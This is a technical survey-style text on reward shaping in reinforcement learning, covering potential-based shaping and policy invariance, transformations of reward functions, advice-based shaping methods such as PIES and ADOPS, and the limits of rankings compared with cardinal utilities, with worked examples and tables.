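Every positive η gives the same ranking, but learning depended strongly on the choice of η in a grid of four rooms with a goal reward of 1. Of the values tested, which ranged from 0.01 to 100, the smallest worked best, and a value of 1 could already make learning worse. In a pinball game with a goal reward of 10,000, the best value was 100. The remark is therefore too strong for learning speed, which can vary with η even though the ranking does not.

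### When one image is not enough

The number of subgoals reached is not always visible in the current state. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to pick up and place several objects, where the first and second pick can look nearly identical. A potential that depends only on the current image must then give both moments the same value.

Okudo and Yamada solve this by giving a potential to the history h, the list of all states visited so far:

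F = γΦ(next history) − Φ(current history)

The sum telescopes as before. If the state includes the history, the proof of policy invariance still holds under the same conditions on bounds and final potentials.

The agent's policy can still ignore the history, because the task's ordinary reward does not depend on it. But the values the agent has to learn do depend on the history. The shaped value of an action is Q\*(s, a) − Φ(h), so the same action in the same grid cell has different shaped values before and after the agent reaches a subgoal. If the agent has a single table entry for that cell, the difference acts as noise.

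In the four-room grid, ten participants each named two subgoals. Okudo and Yamada compared the resulting potential with one based on random subgoals and with a simpler potential that was η in the subgoal cells and 0 elsewhere.

| Potential | Average number of runs before the agent finished within 50 steps |
|---|---|
| Number of participants' subgoals reached | 35.9 |
| Number of random subgoals reached | 37.7 |
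| None | 53.9 |
| η in the subgoal cells only | 376 |

The simpler potential did significantly worse than all the others, which did not differ significantly from one another. It rewards the agent for entering a subgoal cell but cancels that reward as soon as the agent leaves, even if the agent is moving in the right direction. A potential that counts subgoals stays high after the agent moves on. Random subgoals did well here because about 65% of them happened to lie on a best route. In a task where a robot arm had to pick up a box and move it, none of the random subgoals did. The final success rate was 73% with people's subgoals, 53% with random ones and 63% without shaping, though these differences were not significant either.

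A full history is rarely necessary. A reward machine is a small diagram of a task's stages, with rules for moving between them, and the current stage can replace the history that led to it. When an agent is unsure which stage it has reached, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses the average potential over the possible stages, weighted by their probabilities. For example, suppose the potential is the number of stages completed. If the agent is 70% sure that it has completed two stages and otherwise has completed one, the average potential is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7.

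A potential defined on histories can also use models that predict changes in progress. These predictions may not sum to zero around a loop. If a model predicts a net gain of 0.1 per lap, using its predictions directly as rewards encourages the agent to circle. A program can instead add up all the predicted changes so far and use the total as the potential of the history. The total still grows by 0.1 per lap, but discounting shrinks its contribution to the return towards zero, so the agent gains no advantage by circling forever.

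### Whether the rewards meet the theorem's conditions

A learned potential preserves the optimal policies only if the program uses it in the discounted shaping term, sets it to zero where the task ends, and adds the term to the task's own reward. Several methods that refer to the theorem of Ng and colleagues, or resemble the shaping it describes, leave out one of these steps.

| Method | Extra reward for progress | At the end of a run | Separate reward for the task |
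|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-PBRS | γΦ(next) − Φ(current) | Potential of zero | Yes |
| Event2Reward | γᵏΦ(next) − Φ(current), after k steps | Potential of zero | Yes |
| PRIME, in simulation | Φ(next) − Φ(current), with Φ = −distance | Distance of zero on success | Yes |
| ProgAgent | γΦ(next) − Φ(current) | Potential keeps its value | No |
| AtomicRL | γΦ(next) − Φ(current) | No shaping term on the last step | Yes |

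VLM-PBRS meets the conditions. In its experiments, runs ended only at a time limit of 500 or 280 steps, so the zero rule made little difference. At γ = 0.99, leaving the potential in place would have added at most 0.006 to the return with the 500-step limit and 0.054 with the 280-step limit.

Event2Reward meets them too. Its simulated agents choose up to five actions at once, so k steps pass between two predictions and the discount has to be γᵏ. At a time limit, the program sets the next potential to zero and adds no estimate of later rewards, which is consistent with treating the limit as the end of the task. The step that completes a task earns 1 − Φ, which is only 0.05 from a state with a predicted progress of 0.95. Failing from that state earns −0.95, so success is still better by 1.

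PRIME's reward in simulation leaves out the discount factor, and Wang and colleagues do not claim policy invariance. Because the potential is the negative of the distance, leaving out the factor penalises each extra step. This could favour early failure in a task where failure ends the run.

In *ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026), a network learns from expert videos to predict from an image what fraction of the task is complete. Tan, Adineera and Kim use this prediction as a potential, with the correct discount, and cite the theorem as a guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. But their algorithm uses no reward other than the shaping term. Without another reward, all policies are equally good, and a shaping term that met every condition of the theorem would keep them equally good, so the agent could not learn which policy completes the task.

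The agent can learn without a task reward because the potential does not drop to zero when a run stops, so the return keeps the term γᵀΦ(last state). With γ = 0.99 and runs of 100 steps, this term is 0.37 for a run that ends with a predicted progress of 1, and 0.07 for one that ends at 0.2. The term would be an error in ordinary shaping, but here it is the only incentive to finish. Accurate predictions are therefore important, because no task reward corrects them. The training method makes accuracy harder to achieve by pushing predicted progress towards zero for all states from the agent's own runs, including successful runs.

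Tan, Adineera and Kim report that ProgAgent reached success rates of 98.8%, 73.5% and 72.6% on three tasks learned one after another. Rank2Reward, which learns a reward from the order of video frames, reached 43.1%, 54.8% and 61.7%. ProgAgent also has two mechanisms against forgetting earlier tasks, so the comparison does not show how much its reward contributed.

*AtomicRL* (2026) splits a robot's task into subtasks and bases the potential on the number of the current subtask plus the progress within it. The program stores the last potential and subtracts it on the next step, as a changing potential requires. On the last step of a run, however, it omits the shaping term instead of setting the potential to zero. Grześ had proposed omitting the term as a repair and later found it insufficient. The method also reduces the weight of the shaping reward during training, so the error shrinks as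 the agent improves.

Comparisons can also rank the contributions of several agents. *MARS-RA* (2026) turns such rankings into scores and uses the scores as a potential that changes during training. Its shaping term has the form that Devlin and Kudenko proved safe for changing potentials.

Some designers give up policy invariance on purpose. *Tev* (2026) trains agents on long tasks where a program checks the final result, and rewards each change in a progress score that reaches 1 exactly when the check succeeds. A failed run that got further has a higher return than one that didn't, whereas the original reward gives both the same return. Any successful run still scores higher than any failed one. But when no policy can succeed every time, a policy with a better chance of success may make less progress in the runs that fail, so the two rewards can have different optimal policies.

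## Which changes to a reward function preserve optimal behaviour

Besides adding shaping terms, designers multiply rewards by a constant, add a small amount to the reward at every step, or clip large values, often without thinking of this as changing the task. Some of these changes preserve the optimal policies in every task, and others only in certain tasks. Changing the reward values while keeping their order can change the best choice even in a deterministic task, although changing a potential's values in the same way leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

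### Scaling every reward

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues treat this as a familiar fact from utility theory. A factor of zero would make all policies equally good, and a negative factor would reverse the ranking.

The factor has to apply to the whole reward. In the earlier choice between a risky shortcut and a safe detour, the goal was worth 1 and the detour became better once the penalty for falling exceeded about 2.5. With a penalty of 2, the shortcut is better, and it is still better if both the penalty and the goal reward are doubled. Doubling only the penalty makes the detour better.

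### Adding a constant to every reward

In an endless task with γ below 1, adding k to every reward adds k/(1 − γ) to every return, so the order of policies stays the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this is a case of potential shaping. If every state has a potential of −k/(1 − γ), the shaping term equals k on every step.

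When runs can end, the agent receives the constant only while the run lasts, so a positive constant adds more to the return of a longer run. Suppose every move in the corridor earns an extra 0.2, with γ = 0.9. An agent in s4 that enters the goal collects 1.2, while one that wanders forever collects 0.2/0.1 = 2. Wandering becomes the best policy from every cell once the constant exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.11.

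A negative constant favours short runs, which is dangerous if a run can end badly. At the edge of the gorge, the agent could walk to the goal in 20 steps or jump and end the run after one. Without a constant, walking is worth about 0.135 and jumping 0. A penalty of 0.02 per step lowers these values to about −0.04 and −0.02, so the agent jumps. The common reward of −1 per step may therefore be unsafe in a maze with a pit, though it is safe if the exit is the only terminal state.

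A designer can still shift the rewards safely by using the constant potential but setting it to zero at terminal states. In the corridor, each ordinary step then earns an extra 0.2, but the step into the goal earns an extra 2. Entering the goal from s4 is worth 3 and wandering is worth 2, which restores the original difference of 1. Müller and Kudenko's offset in Mountain Car and Cart Pole works this way.

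### Moving reward between possible next states

A reward can depend on which next state the agent reaches. In the earlier peg example, a push inserted the peg 30% of the time, for a reward of 1, and otherwise dropped it, for a reward of 0, so the expected reward for pushing was 0.3. The designer could keep the same expected reward by giving 0.3 for every push. The designer could also give 0 for inserting the peg and about 0.43 for dropping it, because 0.7 × 0.43 is about 0.3.

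All these rewards have the same optimal policies and the same Q\*, because the Bellman equation uses only the expected reward for each action. Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.1 that the only way to change the reward and preserve Q\* is to redistribute it over next states without changing the expected reward for any action in any state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, there is nothing to redistribute.

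Redistribution is safe only while the transition probabilities stay the same. Suppose the robot can also hand the peg to a person for a guaranteed reward of 0.2. Pushing is better under both the original reward and the redistributed one, which pays for dropping the peg. If a better gripper then raises the chance of insertion to 60%, pushing is worth 0.6 under the original reward. Under the redistributed reward it is worth only 0.4 × 0.43, or about 0.17, so the robot hands the peg over. Scaling and potential shaping do not have this problem, because neither depends on the transition probabilities.

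The error can be as large as one likes. Suppose the reward is x for inserting the peg and y for dropping it. To keep the expected reward at 0.3 with the old gripper but make it −5 with the new one, the designer would solve

0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3

0.6x + 0.4y = −5

The solution is x ≈ −12.07 and y = 5.6. Such equations have a solution whenever the two sets of probabilities differ, which is the idea behind Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues. This matters when a program learns a reward in simulation and uses it on a real robot. If the training data fit a reward and its redistributed versions equally well, the learned reward may be badly wrong for any action whose outcomes have slightly different probabilities in reality.

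### Recoding rewards and recoding potentials

Transforming rewards without changing their order can still change which behaviour is optimal. Suppose an agent chooses between two deterministic routes of two steps each, without discounting. The first gives rewards of 2 and 2, and the second gives 3 and 0, so the first has the higher return, 4 compared with 3. Squaring the rewards preserves their order, since 0, 2 and 3 become 0, 4 and 9, but the second route now has the higher return, 9 compared with 8. A return is a sum, so it depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order.

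With discounting, recoding the rewards can change the best choice even if each run has only one reward. If the discount factor is 0.9, a nearby goal that gives 1 on the first step is worth 1, and a distant goal that gives 2 on the fifth step is worth 2 × 0.9⁴, or about 1.31, so the distant goal is better. Recoding the 2 as 1.5 preserves the order of the rewards but lowers the distant goal's value to about 0.98, so the nearby goal becomes better.

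Clipping causes a similar problem, and also makes some different rewards equal. Earlier work on the video game Montezuma's Revenge clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, so rewards of 1,000 and 2,000 both became 1. When Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the game in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, they avoided clipping because it might change the optimal policies. They divided the rewards by 1,000 instead, which keeps the ratios between them.

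Recoding a potential has no such effect. In the two-route example, suppose the potential is 1 at the starting state, 2 at the middle state of the first route, 3 at the middle state of the second, and 0 at the terminal state.

| Reward used | First route | Second route |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Squared rewards | 4 + 4 = 8 | 9 + 0 = 9 |
| Original rewards with shaping, potentials 1, 2 and 3 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
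| Original rewards with shaping, squared potentials 1, 4 and 9 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so squaring them doesn't change the total shaping reward. Any transformation of the potential preserves optimal behaviour if it leaves terminal states at zero and, in tasks with infinitely many states, keeps the potential bounded.

The designer has to apply any recoding, such as clipping or compression, to the potential before computing the shaping terms. Recoding the shaping terms themselves can change which behaviour is optimal. Without discounting, for example, reducing each term to its sign gives +1 for moving up the ranking and −1 for moving down. This is the same reward that let an agent gain reward by repeatedly building and scattering a stack of blocks.

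### What is safe in one known task

If the transition probabilities are known and fixed, many more changes are safe. Skalse and colleagues give the exact condition. A new reward R′ has the same optimal actions as the old one if some function Ψ gives each state a number such that

expected value of [R′ + γΨ(next state)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality exactly when a was optimal under the old reward. Their Theorem 3.2 shows that no other change preserves the set of optimal policies.

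Ψ is the optimal value function of the new task. The inequality means that no action can achieve more than Ψ(s), and the equality means that the old optimal actions achieve it. A designer can therefore choose any values for Ψ that are zero at terminal states, then choose any rewards that give equality for the optimal actions and strict inequality for all others.

In the corridor, the simplest choice is Ψ = 0 everywhere. Every step right must then earn 0, and every step left can earn any negative amount, such as −5 in s1 and −0.001 in the other cells. Stepping right everywhere is still the only optimal policy. No combination of scaling and potential shaping could produce this reward from the original, because shaping leaves the action gaps unchanged and scaling multiplies them all by the same factor. Here the gap in s1 is 5,000 times as large as the others.

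To use this freedom, the designer has to know which actions are optimal, which means having already solved the task. The condition also preserves only the optimal policies, so the order of the others can change. Suppose one agent bumps into the wall in s1 once and then walks straight to the goal, while another walks to s4 and moves back and forth between s3 and s4 forever. Their original returns are about 0.656 and 0. Under the new reward they are −5 and about −0.004, so the agent that never reaches the goal scores higher. Designers often use learning methods that are not guaranteed to find an optimal policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies.

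### What is safe in every task

A reward that works in one task can fail when the transitions change. Suppose someone opens a door that leads left from s1 straight to the goal. Under the original reward, stepping left from s1 now earns 1 immediately and is the best action. Adding a potential-based shaping term would not change that, but the reward of −5 for stepping left in s1 would keep the agent away from the door.

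Ng and colleagues showed that an added reward must come from a potential if it has to preserve optimal behaviour in every task. For any fixed states, actions and discount factor, if an added reward F does not come from a potential, there are some transition probabilities and some task reward for which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. F may still be harmless in other tasks, including the one the designer has in mind.

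For example, a bonus of 0.2 for each step right in the corridor does not come from a potential. It is harmless when the goal gives a reward of 1, because it is below the harm threshold of about 0.27. But if the goal gives only 0.5, an agent in s4 gets 0.7 for entering the goal and about 0.95 for stepping back and forth forever. A designer can use such a bonus safely if they know the task well enough, but needs a potential to guarantee safety without knowing the transitions or the task reward.

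The theorem also assumes that F stays the same when the task changes. Doubling every reward is the same as adding F = R, which usually does not come from a potential but always preserves optimal behaviour because F changes along with R. Forbes and colleagues use this example to prove that some additions that preserve optimal behaviour are not potential-based. Redistribution is another exception, since the designer adjusts it to the transition probabilities.

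### A catalogue of changes

A change to the reward function can preserve the optimal policies but alter other things that depend on the reward. Skalse and colleagues list what each change preserves in a task with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and γ below 1. They cover optimal policies and policies that act partly at random. A Boltzmann-rational policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)), where a larger β makes the best action more likely. A maximum-entropy policy maximises the return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

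The catalogue also covers two kinds of preference between runs. A noiseless ordering ranks runs by return without error, and may include partial runs of any length. Preferences between lotteries rank probability distributions over complete runs by expected return.

| Change to the reward | Set of optimal policies | Boltzmann and maximum-entropy policies | Order of partial runs | Order of complete runs | Preferences between lotteries |
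|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Preserved | Not preserved | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Potential shaping, equal potentials at all starting states | Preserved | Preserved | Not preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Potential shaping, any potential | Preserved | Preserved | Not preserved | Open | Not preserved |
| Redistribution over next states | Preserved | Preserved | Not preserved | Open | Not preserved |
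| Recoding that keeps order and zero | Not preserved | Not preserved | Depends on the task | Open | Not preserved |
| Any change that meets the condition with Ψ | Preserved | Not preserved | Not preserved | Open | Not preserved |
| Theorem | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.10 | 3.11 | 3.12 |

"Not preserved" means that the change is not safe in general, though it may be safe in particular cases. Adding a constant to the reward has no separate row. It falls under the second row if the task is endless, but if runs can end, it may not preserve even the optimal policies.

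Scaling the rewards affects Boltzmann policies because it scales the differences in value between actions. In s1 of the corridor, stepping right is worth 0.073 more than stepping left. With β = 10, a Boltzmann agent steps right about 67% of the time. If the designer multiplies all rewards by 10, it steps right about 99.9% of the time. Potential shaping leaves the differences between actions, and therefore these probabilities, unchanged.

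The starting potential can change how lotteries over runs are ranked but not which policies are optimal, because an agent cannot choose where it starts. Suppose a run from state A has a return of 3 and a run from state B has a return of 2. If A has a potential of 5 and B has a potential of 0, the shaped returns are −2 and 2. Shaping reverses the order of the two runs but doesn't change the best action in each state. The shaped return of a partial run also depends on the potential of its last state.

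In some tasks, scaling is the only recoding of the rewards that preserves the order of partial runs by return. Skalse and colleagues describe a single state with two actions that give rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice has a return of 1 + γ, the same as taking the second action once, and any recoding that changes the ratio of the rewards breaks this tie. In another of their examples, a single positive reward comes before an endless series of zeros, and any recoding that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero also preserves the order of partial runs.

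Skalse and colleagues did not identify every change to a reward function that preserves the order of complete runs. They leave open whether transforming the rewards in a way that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero can change the order of runs. The squared-reward example shows that it can. With γ = 0.9, the two routes have returns of 3.8 and 3, and squaring each reward changes these to 7.6 and 9, which reverses their order.

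Noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward than perfect ones. If labellers choose between partial runs with the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every step. A program can find each reward from comparisons between that single step and an empty run, whose return is zero. With β = 1, if labellers prefer the step 73% of the time, its reward is 1. Labellers who never made mistakes would prefer any step with a positive reward 100% of the time, so their choices would show only that the reward is positive. The method works only if people make errors at exactly the rates the model predicts.

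### Potentials for actions

A designer may want to recommend an action and not only a state. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, describe how Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to actions in 2003, with the shaping term

F = γΦ(next state, next action) − Φ(current state, current action)

The shaped value of an action is then Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so shaping no longer lowers the values of all actions in a state equally. In s1 of the corridor, a potential of 0.5 for stepping right and 0 for stepping left turns the values of 0.729 and 0.656 into 0.229 and 0.656. An agent that picks the higher value steps left. To act optimally, it has to add Φ(s, a) back to each value before it chooses.

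In 2015, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA) tried to turn any advice into such a potential. The advice is itself a reward, such as +1 for each recommended action. While the agent learns the task, the program learns a potential Φ as a second set of action values, using the negative of the advice as the reward. Once Φ has settled, the shaping term equals the advice on average. DPBA's inventors argued that if Φ starts at zero, the agent does not need to add it back.

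Behboudian and colleagues, who included the original method's first author, showed that this argument is wrong. The agent has to add back the current value of Φ, and the starting value is correct only for the first step. They tested the method in a 2 × 2 grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.3 and bad advice that gave +1 for moving away from the goal. Agents using DPBA did not learn the shortest route, even with more exploration. This is because, when the advice is treated as an ordinary reward, entering the goal from a cell next to it gives a return of 1, but stepping away and back forever gives 1/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.10.

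Adding back the current Φ let the agents learn the shortest route despite the bad advice, but with good advice they learned more slowly than agents given no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative during training. The program therefore adds back a more negative number than the one it used earlier for shaping, which makes the recommended actions look worse.

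### Advice that fades

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns its ordinary action values Q from the task reward alone and learns Φ from the advice separately, as in DPBA. When it chooses the best action, it maximises

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The minus sign is there because Φ is based on the negative of the advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each run until it reaches 0. From then on, the advice has no influence, and the agent can learn the optimal policy even if the advice was bad.

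PIES can use a ranking that doesn't specify how much better one option is than another. In a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, the advice was +1 for choosing right or down and 0 otherwise, which only ranked the directions. Adding this bonus directly to the reward could have made the agent go in circles. With PIES, agents learned faster than without advice, both in this grid and in Cart Pole, where the advice favoured pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning.

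The designer still has to choose how quickly the advice fades. In the 2 × 2 grid, Behboudian and colleagues chose the best of several settings for each kind of advice, which made bad advice fade over 5 runs and good advice over 50. A designer who does not know whether the advice is good cannot make that choice in advance.

### Correcting a bonus action by action

Forbes and colleagues looked for a way to keep an extra reward throughout training. They used random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for exploring. Such a bonus can distract an agent from the game, and in Montezuma's Revenge it is known to encourage risky behaviour.

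Their method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes the bonus only when it would reverse a preference. The program keeps separate estimates of future game rewards and future bonuses. For the game rewards, V_E is the value of the current state under the agent's present policy and Q_E is the value of the chosen action. V_I is the value of future bonuses. From these the program calculates a limit:

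limit = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(next state)

If the action is worse for the game than the current policy (Q_E < V_E), the program lowers any bonus above the limit to just below it. Otherwise, it raises any bonus below the limit to the limit.

For example, suppose V_E = 5, Q_E = 4, V_I = 2, V_I(next state) = 3 and γ = 0.9. The limit on the bonus is 5 − 4 + 2 − 2.7 = 0.3. With a bonus of 1.5, the action would have a combined value of 4 + 1.5 + 2.7 = 8.2, compared with 5 + 2 = 7 for the current policy. The agent would therefore prefer an action that is worse for the game. ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.3, which brings the action's combined value just below 7.

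Unlike a potential, the corrected bonus can make the total bonus in a run depend on the agent's actions. As in the condition with Ψ, it only has to preserve the distinction between optimal and other actions. But ADOPS has to estimate that distinction while the agent is learning, whereas a potential preserves the optimal policies without any such estimates. The proof by Forbes and colleagues assumes accurate values and a learning method that never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state would be clearly better.

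Forbes and colleagues compared ADOPS with three earlier ways of preventing a bonus from changing the optimal behaviour. One subtracts the accumulated bonus at the end of the run, another subtracts each bonus after a delay, and the third, an adapted version of PIES, fades out the bonus itself. They also tested a version of ADOPS that phases in its corrections during training, because the value estimates are poor at first.

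| Treatment of the exploration bonus | Game score compared with the unmodified bonus |
|---|---|
| Subtracted at the end of the run | Never scored |
| Subtracted one step later | Significantly lower |
| Faded out by the middle of training | High at first, lower at the end (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | Higher on average |
| ADOPS with corrections phased in | Significantly higher (p = 0.038) |

Most results come from 20 training runs per method, but each version of the delayed subtraction had only ten runs and each version of the subtraction at the end had only one. Subtracting at the end failed because of discounting. With γ = 0.99, cancelling an early bonus at the end of a 4,500-step run requires subtracting roughly 10¹⁹ times as much, and the agents responded by standing still.

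The scores of agents with the fading bonus dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. From the middle of training, these agents received exactly the game's reward, so the optimal policies were unchanged, but they learned less from it than agents that still received a bonus.

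## Where a ranking alone cannot settle the best action

In potential-based shaping, the ranking guides learning while the task's reward determines which policies are optimal. In some tasks, a designer can drop the reward and have the agent move to the highest-ranked state within reach. But when actions carry different penalties or have uncertain outcomes, the ranking may not determine the best action, because the best action can depend on which numbers are assigned to the states, even if they all fit the same ranking.

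### When moving up the ranking is enough

Suppose each action has only one possible outcome, entering the only goal gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and γ is below 1. Moving to any state other than the goal is then worth γV\*(next state). Since γ is the same for every move, the best of these moves leads to the state with the highest V\*. The designer has to put the goal at the top of the ranking by hand because its V\* is 0, even though entering it is worth 1 and no other move is worth more than γ.

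Only the order of the successors matters here, so in the corridor, an agent that always moves to the highest-ranked neighbour behaves the same whether the cells have their optimal values or the numbers 1 to 4. The rule also works if every move has the same penalty, because the penalty is no reason to prefer one move over another. It fails without discounting if the only reward is at the goal. Every cell from which the agent can reach the goal then has a V\* of 1, so these cells all tie and the agent may wander forever.

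A ranking can lead the agent to the goal without matching V\*. In a task with finitely many states, it does so if every state on the way has a higher-ranked successor and no higher-ranked successor is a dead end. *Graph Learning for Planning* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2024) mentions such rankings, which planning researchers call descending and dead-end avoiding. The agent may still take a longer route than necessary.

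Mistakes in the ranking matter more without a task reward. In the earlier example of a goal behind a wall, an agent that only follows the Manhattan ranking never walks around the wall. If the same ranking were used to shape a task reward, the route around the wall would stay optimal.

### Costs on the way

Suppose the agent has two actions and there is no discounting. The first gives no reward and leads to a state worth 5. The second gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state worth 4. The totals are 5 and 6, so the second action is better. Changing the 5 to 50 keeps the order of the two states but changes the totals to 50 and 6, so the first action now looks better.

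The first action is better only if its successor is worth at least 2 more than the other successor. The ranking shows that the difference is positive, but not whether it exceeds 2. Using 50 and 4 as potentials would do no harm, since the second action would still be better by 1.

Ranking the actions instead of the states would determine the best action. But to rank them, someone must decide whether an immediate reward of 2 makes up for a worse next state, which requires knowing how much worse that state is.

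### A sure outcome or a gamble

A ranking can also fail to settle the best action when outcomes depend on chance, even if no action carries a penalty. Suppose a drone is low on battery. It can land in a nearby field, which is safe but inconvenient, or try to fly home, with an even chance of arriving or crashing. The designer ranks home above the field and the field above a crash.

| Value of home, field, crash | Landing in the field | Flying home | Better choice |
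|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Field |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Home |

Both rows fit the designer's ranking, and they recommend opposite actions.

The ranking alone does settle some choices between gambles. Suppose a second route home also has a 50% chance of success, but the drone lands in the field if it fails. This route is better than the first whatever numbers the designer assigns to the ranked states. In general, one action is at least as good as another under every such numbering if, for each rank, it is at least as likely to reach that rank or a higher one. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. Neither landing in the field nor taking the first route dominates the other, because landing in the field avoids a crash but only the first route can reach home.

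### Utility from choices between gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) how to use choices between gambles to measure how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking leaves out. The designer gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For each outcome in between, the designer looks for the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that is exactly as good as getting that outcome for certain.

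The drone's designer has to decide how likely a safe arrival must be for the flight to be as good as landing in the field. If the answer is 60%, the field has a utility of 0.6, because the flight's expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0. To find this probability, the designer can compare the two options at a 50% chance of safe arrival, then halve the remaining range after each answer. Seven answers narrow the range to less than one percentage point.

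The designer can also use the resulting numbers to choose between gambles they have never considered. Suppose one plan has a 50% chance of reaching the field, another has a 25% chance of reaching home, and both otherwise end in a crash. The field is as good as a 60% chance of home, so the first plan is as good as a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance of home, which makes it better than the second.

This reasoning needs four conditions. Preferences between gambles must be complete and transitive, as a ranking of states must be before it can be numbered. Continuity requires that there be some probability at which the designer is indifferent between the middle outcome and a gamble on the other two. A designer who would accept no risk of a crash, however small, violates continuity. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference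 between them. Replacing the field with an equivalent gamble in the last example relied on independence.

If all four hold, there are utilities whose expected value ranks every gamble as the designer does. These utilities are unique up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, so they carry cardinal information. That information comes from the designer's answers about risk, which the ranking did not contain. Asking people which of two pictures shows more progress does not provide it, even if a program turns their answers into Bradley–Terry scores, because neither picture involves a gamble.

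### Optimisation defined by order alone

Some researchers define optimisation as any process that reliably moves the world to states that rank higher in some ordering. The process need not involve an agent. For example, if gas molecules start out separated in a container and the ordering ranks mixed states higher, the gas optimises as it mixes. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a post from the 2024 virtual AI Safety Camp, argues that this definition is too weak to compare agents.

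The first difficulty is that a ranking of states doesn't specify when to compare outcomes, even when those outcomes are certain. Suppose one agent reaches rank 5 at step 10 but has fallen to rank 2 by step 20, while another stays at rank 3 throughout. The first is ahead at step 10 and the second at step 20. If the task has a fixed end, that is a natural time to compare them, but in an endless task someone has to choose a time or a test for when the world has settled.

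Averaging over time would avoid choosing a moment, but ranks have no average. Numbering the states 0, 1, 2 and so on would make averaging possible, though the post calls this "an unjustified hack". A ranking does let us compare quantiles, such as each agent's worst, median or best state. Comparing best states favours an agent that reaches a peak once, while comparing worst states favours one that prevents decline. Requiring that the world never get worse would rule out any agent that accepts a setback for the sake of later progress.

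Alex Altair, whose measures of optimisation the post discusses, objects in a comment that there is no need to combine states over time, because the quality of the later states makes the earlier ones irrelevant. That suits a task where only the final result counts, but it doesn't settle which state is final or how to choose between actions whose outcomes depend on chance.

The post compares two agents whose outcomes depend on chance. The first reaches the best state or the third-best, each with probability 0.5. The second reaches the second-best state with probability 0.99 and the fourth-best with probability 0.01. If the four states are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first agent is slightly better, with an expected value of 3 against 2.98. If they are worth 10, 9, 2 and 1, the second is clearly better, with 8.92 against 6.

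As a repair, the post considers Altair's proposal to measure how hard each state is to reach by luck. It requires a reference distribution, which gives each state a probability, for example the probability that some standard agent ends up there. A state's score is

−log₂(probability of a state at least as good)

A state in the top quarter of the reference distribution scores 2 bits, and one in the top eighth scores 3 bits. These scores are numbers, so they can be averaged.

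The scores depend on the reference distribution, however. The table applies two of them to the same four states and the same two agents.

| State or agent | First reference: probability | Score | Second reference: probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.25 | 2 | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| Second-best | 0.25 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.32 |
| Third-best | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.74 |
| Fourth-best | 0.25 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
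| First agent, average | | 1.21 | | 2.03 |
| Second agent, average | | 0.99 | | 2.30 |

Which agent is better depends on the reference, even though the ranking is the same, so the repair takes its cardinal information from outside the ranking. Giving every state the same probability does not avoid this. Suppose each of the two lower states is split into four equally good variants. Equal probabilities over the resulting ten states give exactly the second reference, so describing the failures in more detail would change which agent is better.

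The post acknowledges that, with these scores, finding the best agent means maximising reward, and concludes that this casts doubt on how useful the ordinal definition is. That conclusion is sound when outcomes are uncertain, except in cases of dominance. The post does not settle when an ordering of states could give an approximate ordering of whole runs without numbers.

### Rankings that guide a search

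A ranking alone is much more useful in planning, where a program uses a model of the task to find a sequence of actions before carrying any out. Greedy best-first search keeps a list of states that it has found but not yet explored. At each step it takes the state with the lowest heuristic value, usually an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and adds that state's successors to the list. The values determine only which state comes next, so applying a strictly increasing function to the heuristic leaves the search unchanged, as *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics* (Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2016) points out. After a bad choice, the planner loses time but can return to another state on its list, unlike a robot that has already dropped its peg.

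Garrett and colleagues compared two ways of learning a heuristic from at most ten solved problems in each domain. One used regression to predict the remaining distance to the goal, and the other learned a ranking by penalising pairs of states placed in the wrong order. Both used the same features of an approximate plan produced by FF, a standard heuristic. The table shows how many new problems the planner solved when given 30 minutes for each.

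| Domain | FF alone | Regression | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | 14 | 15 | 34 |
| Transport | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Parking | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| No-mystery | 4 | 2 | 2 |

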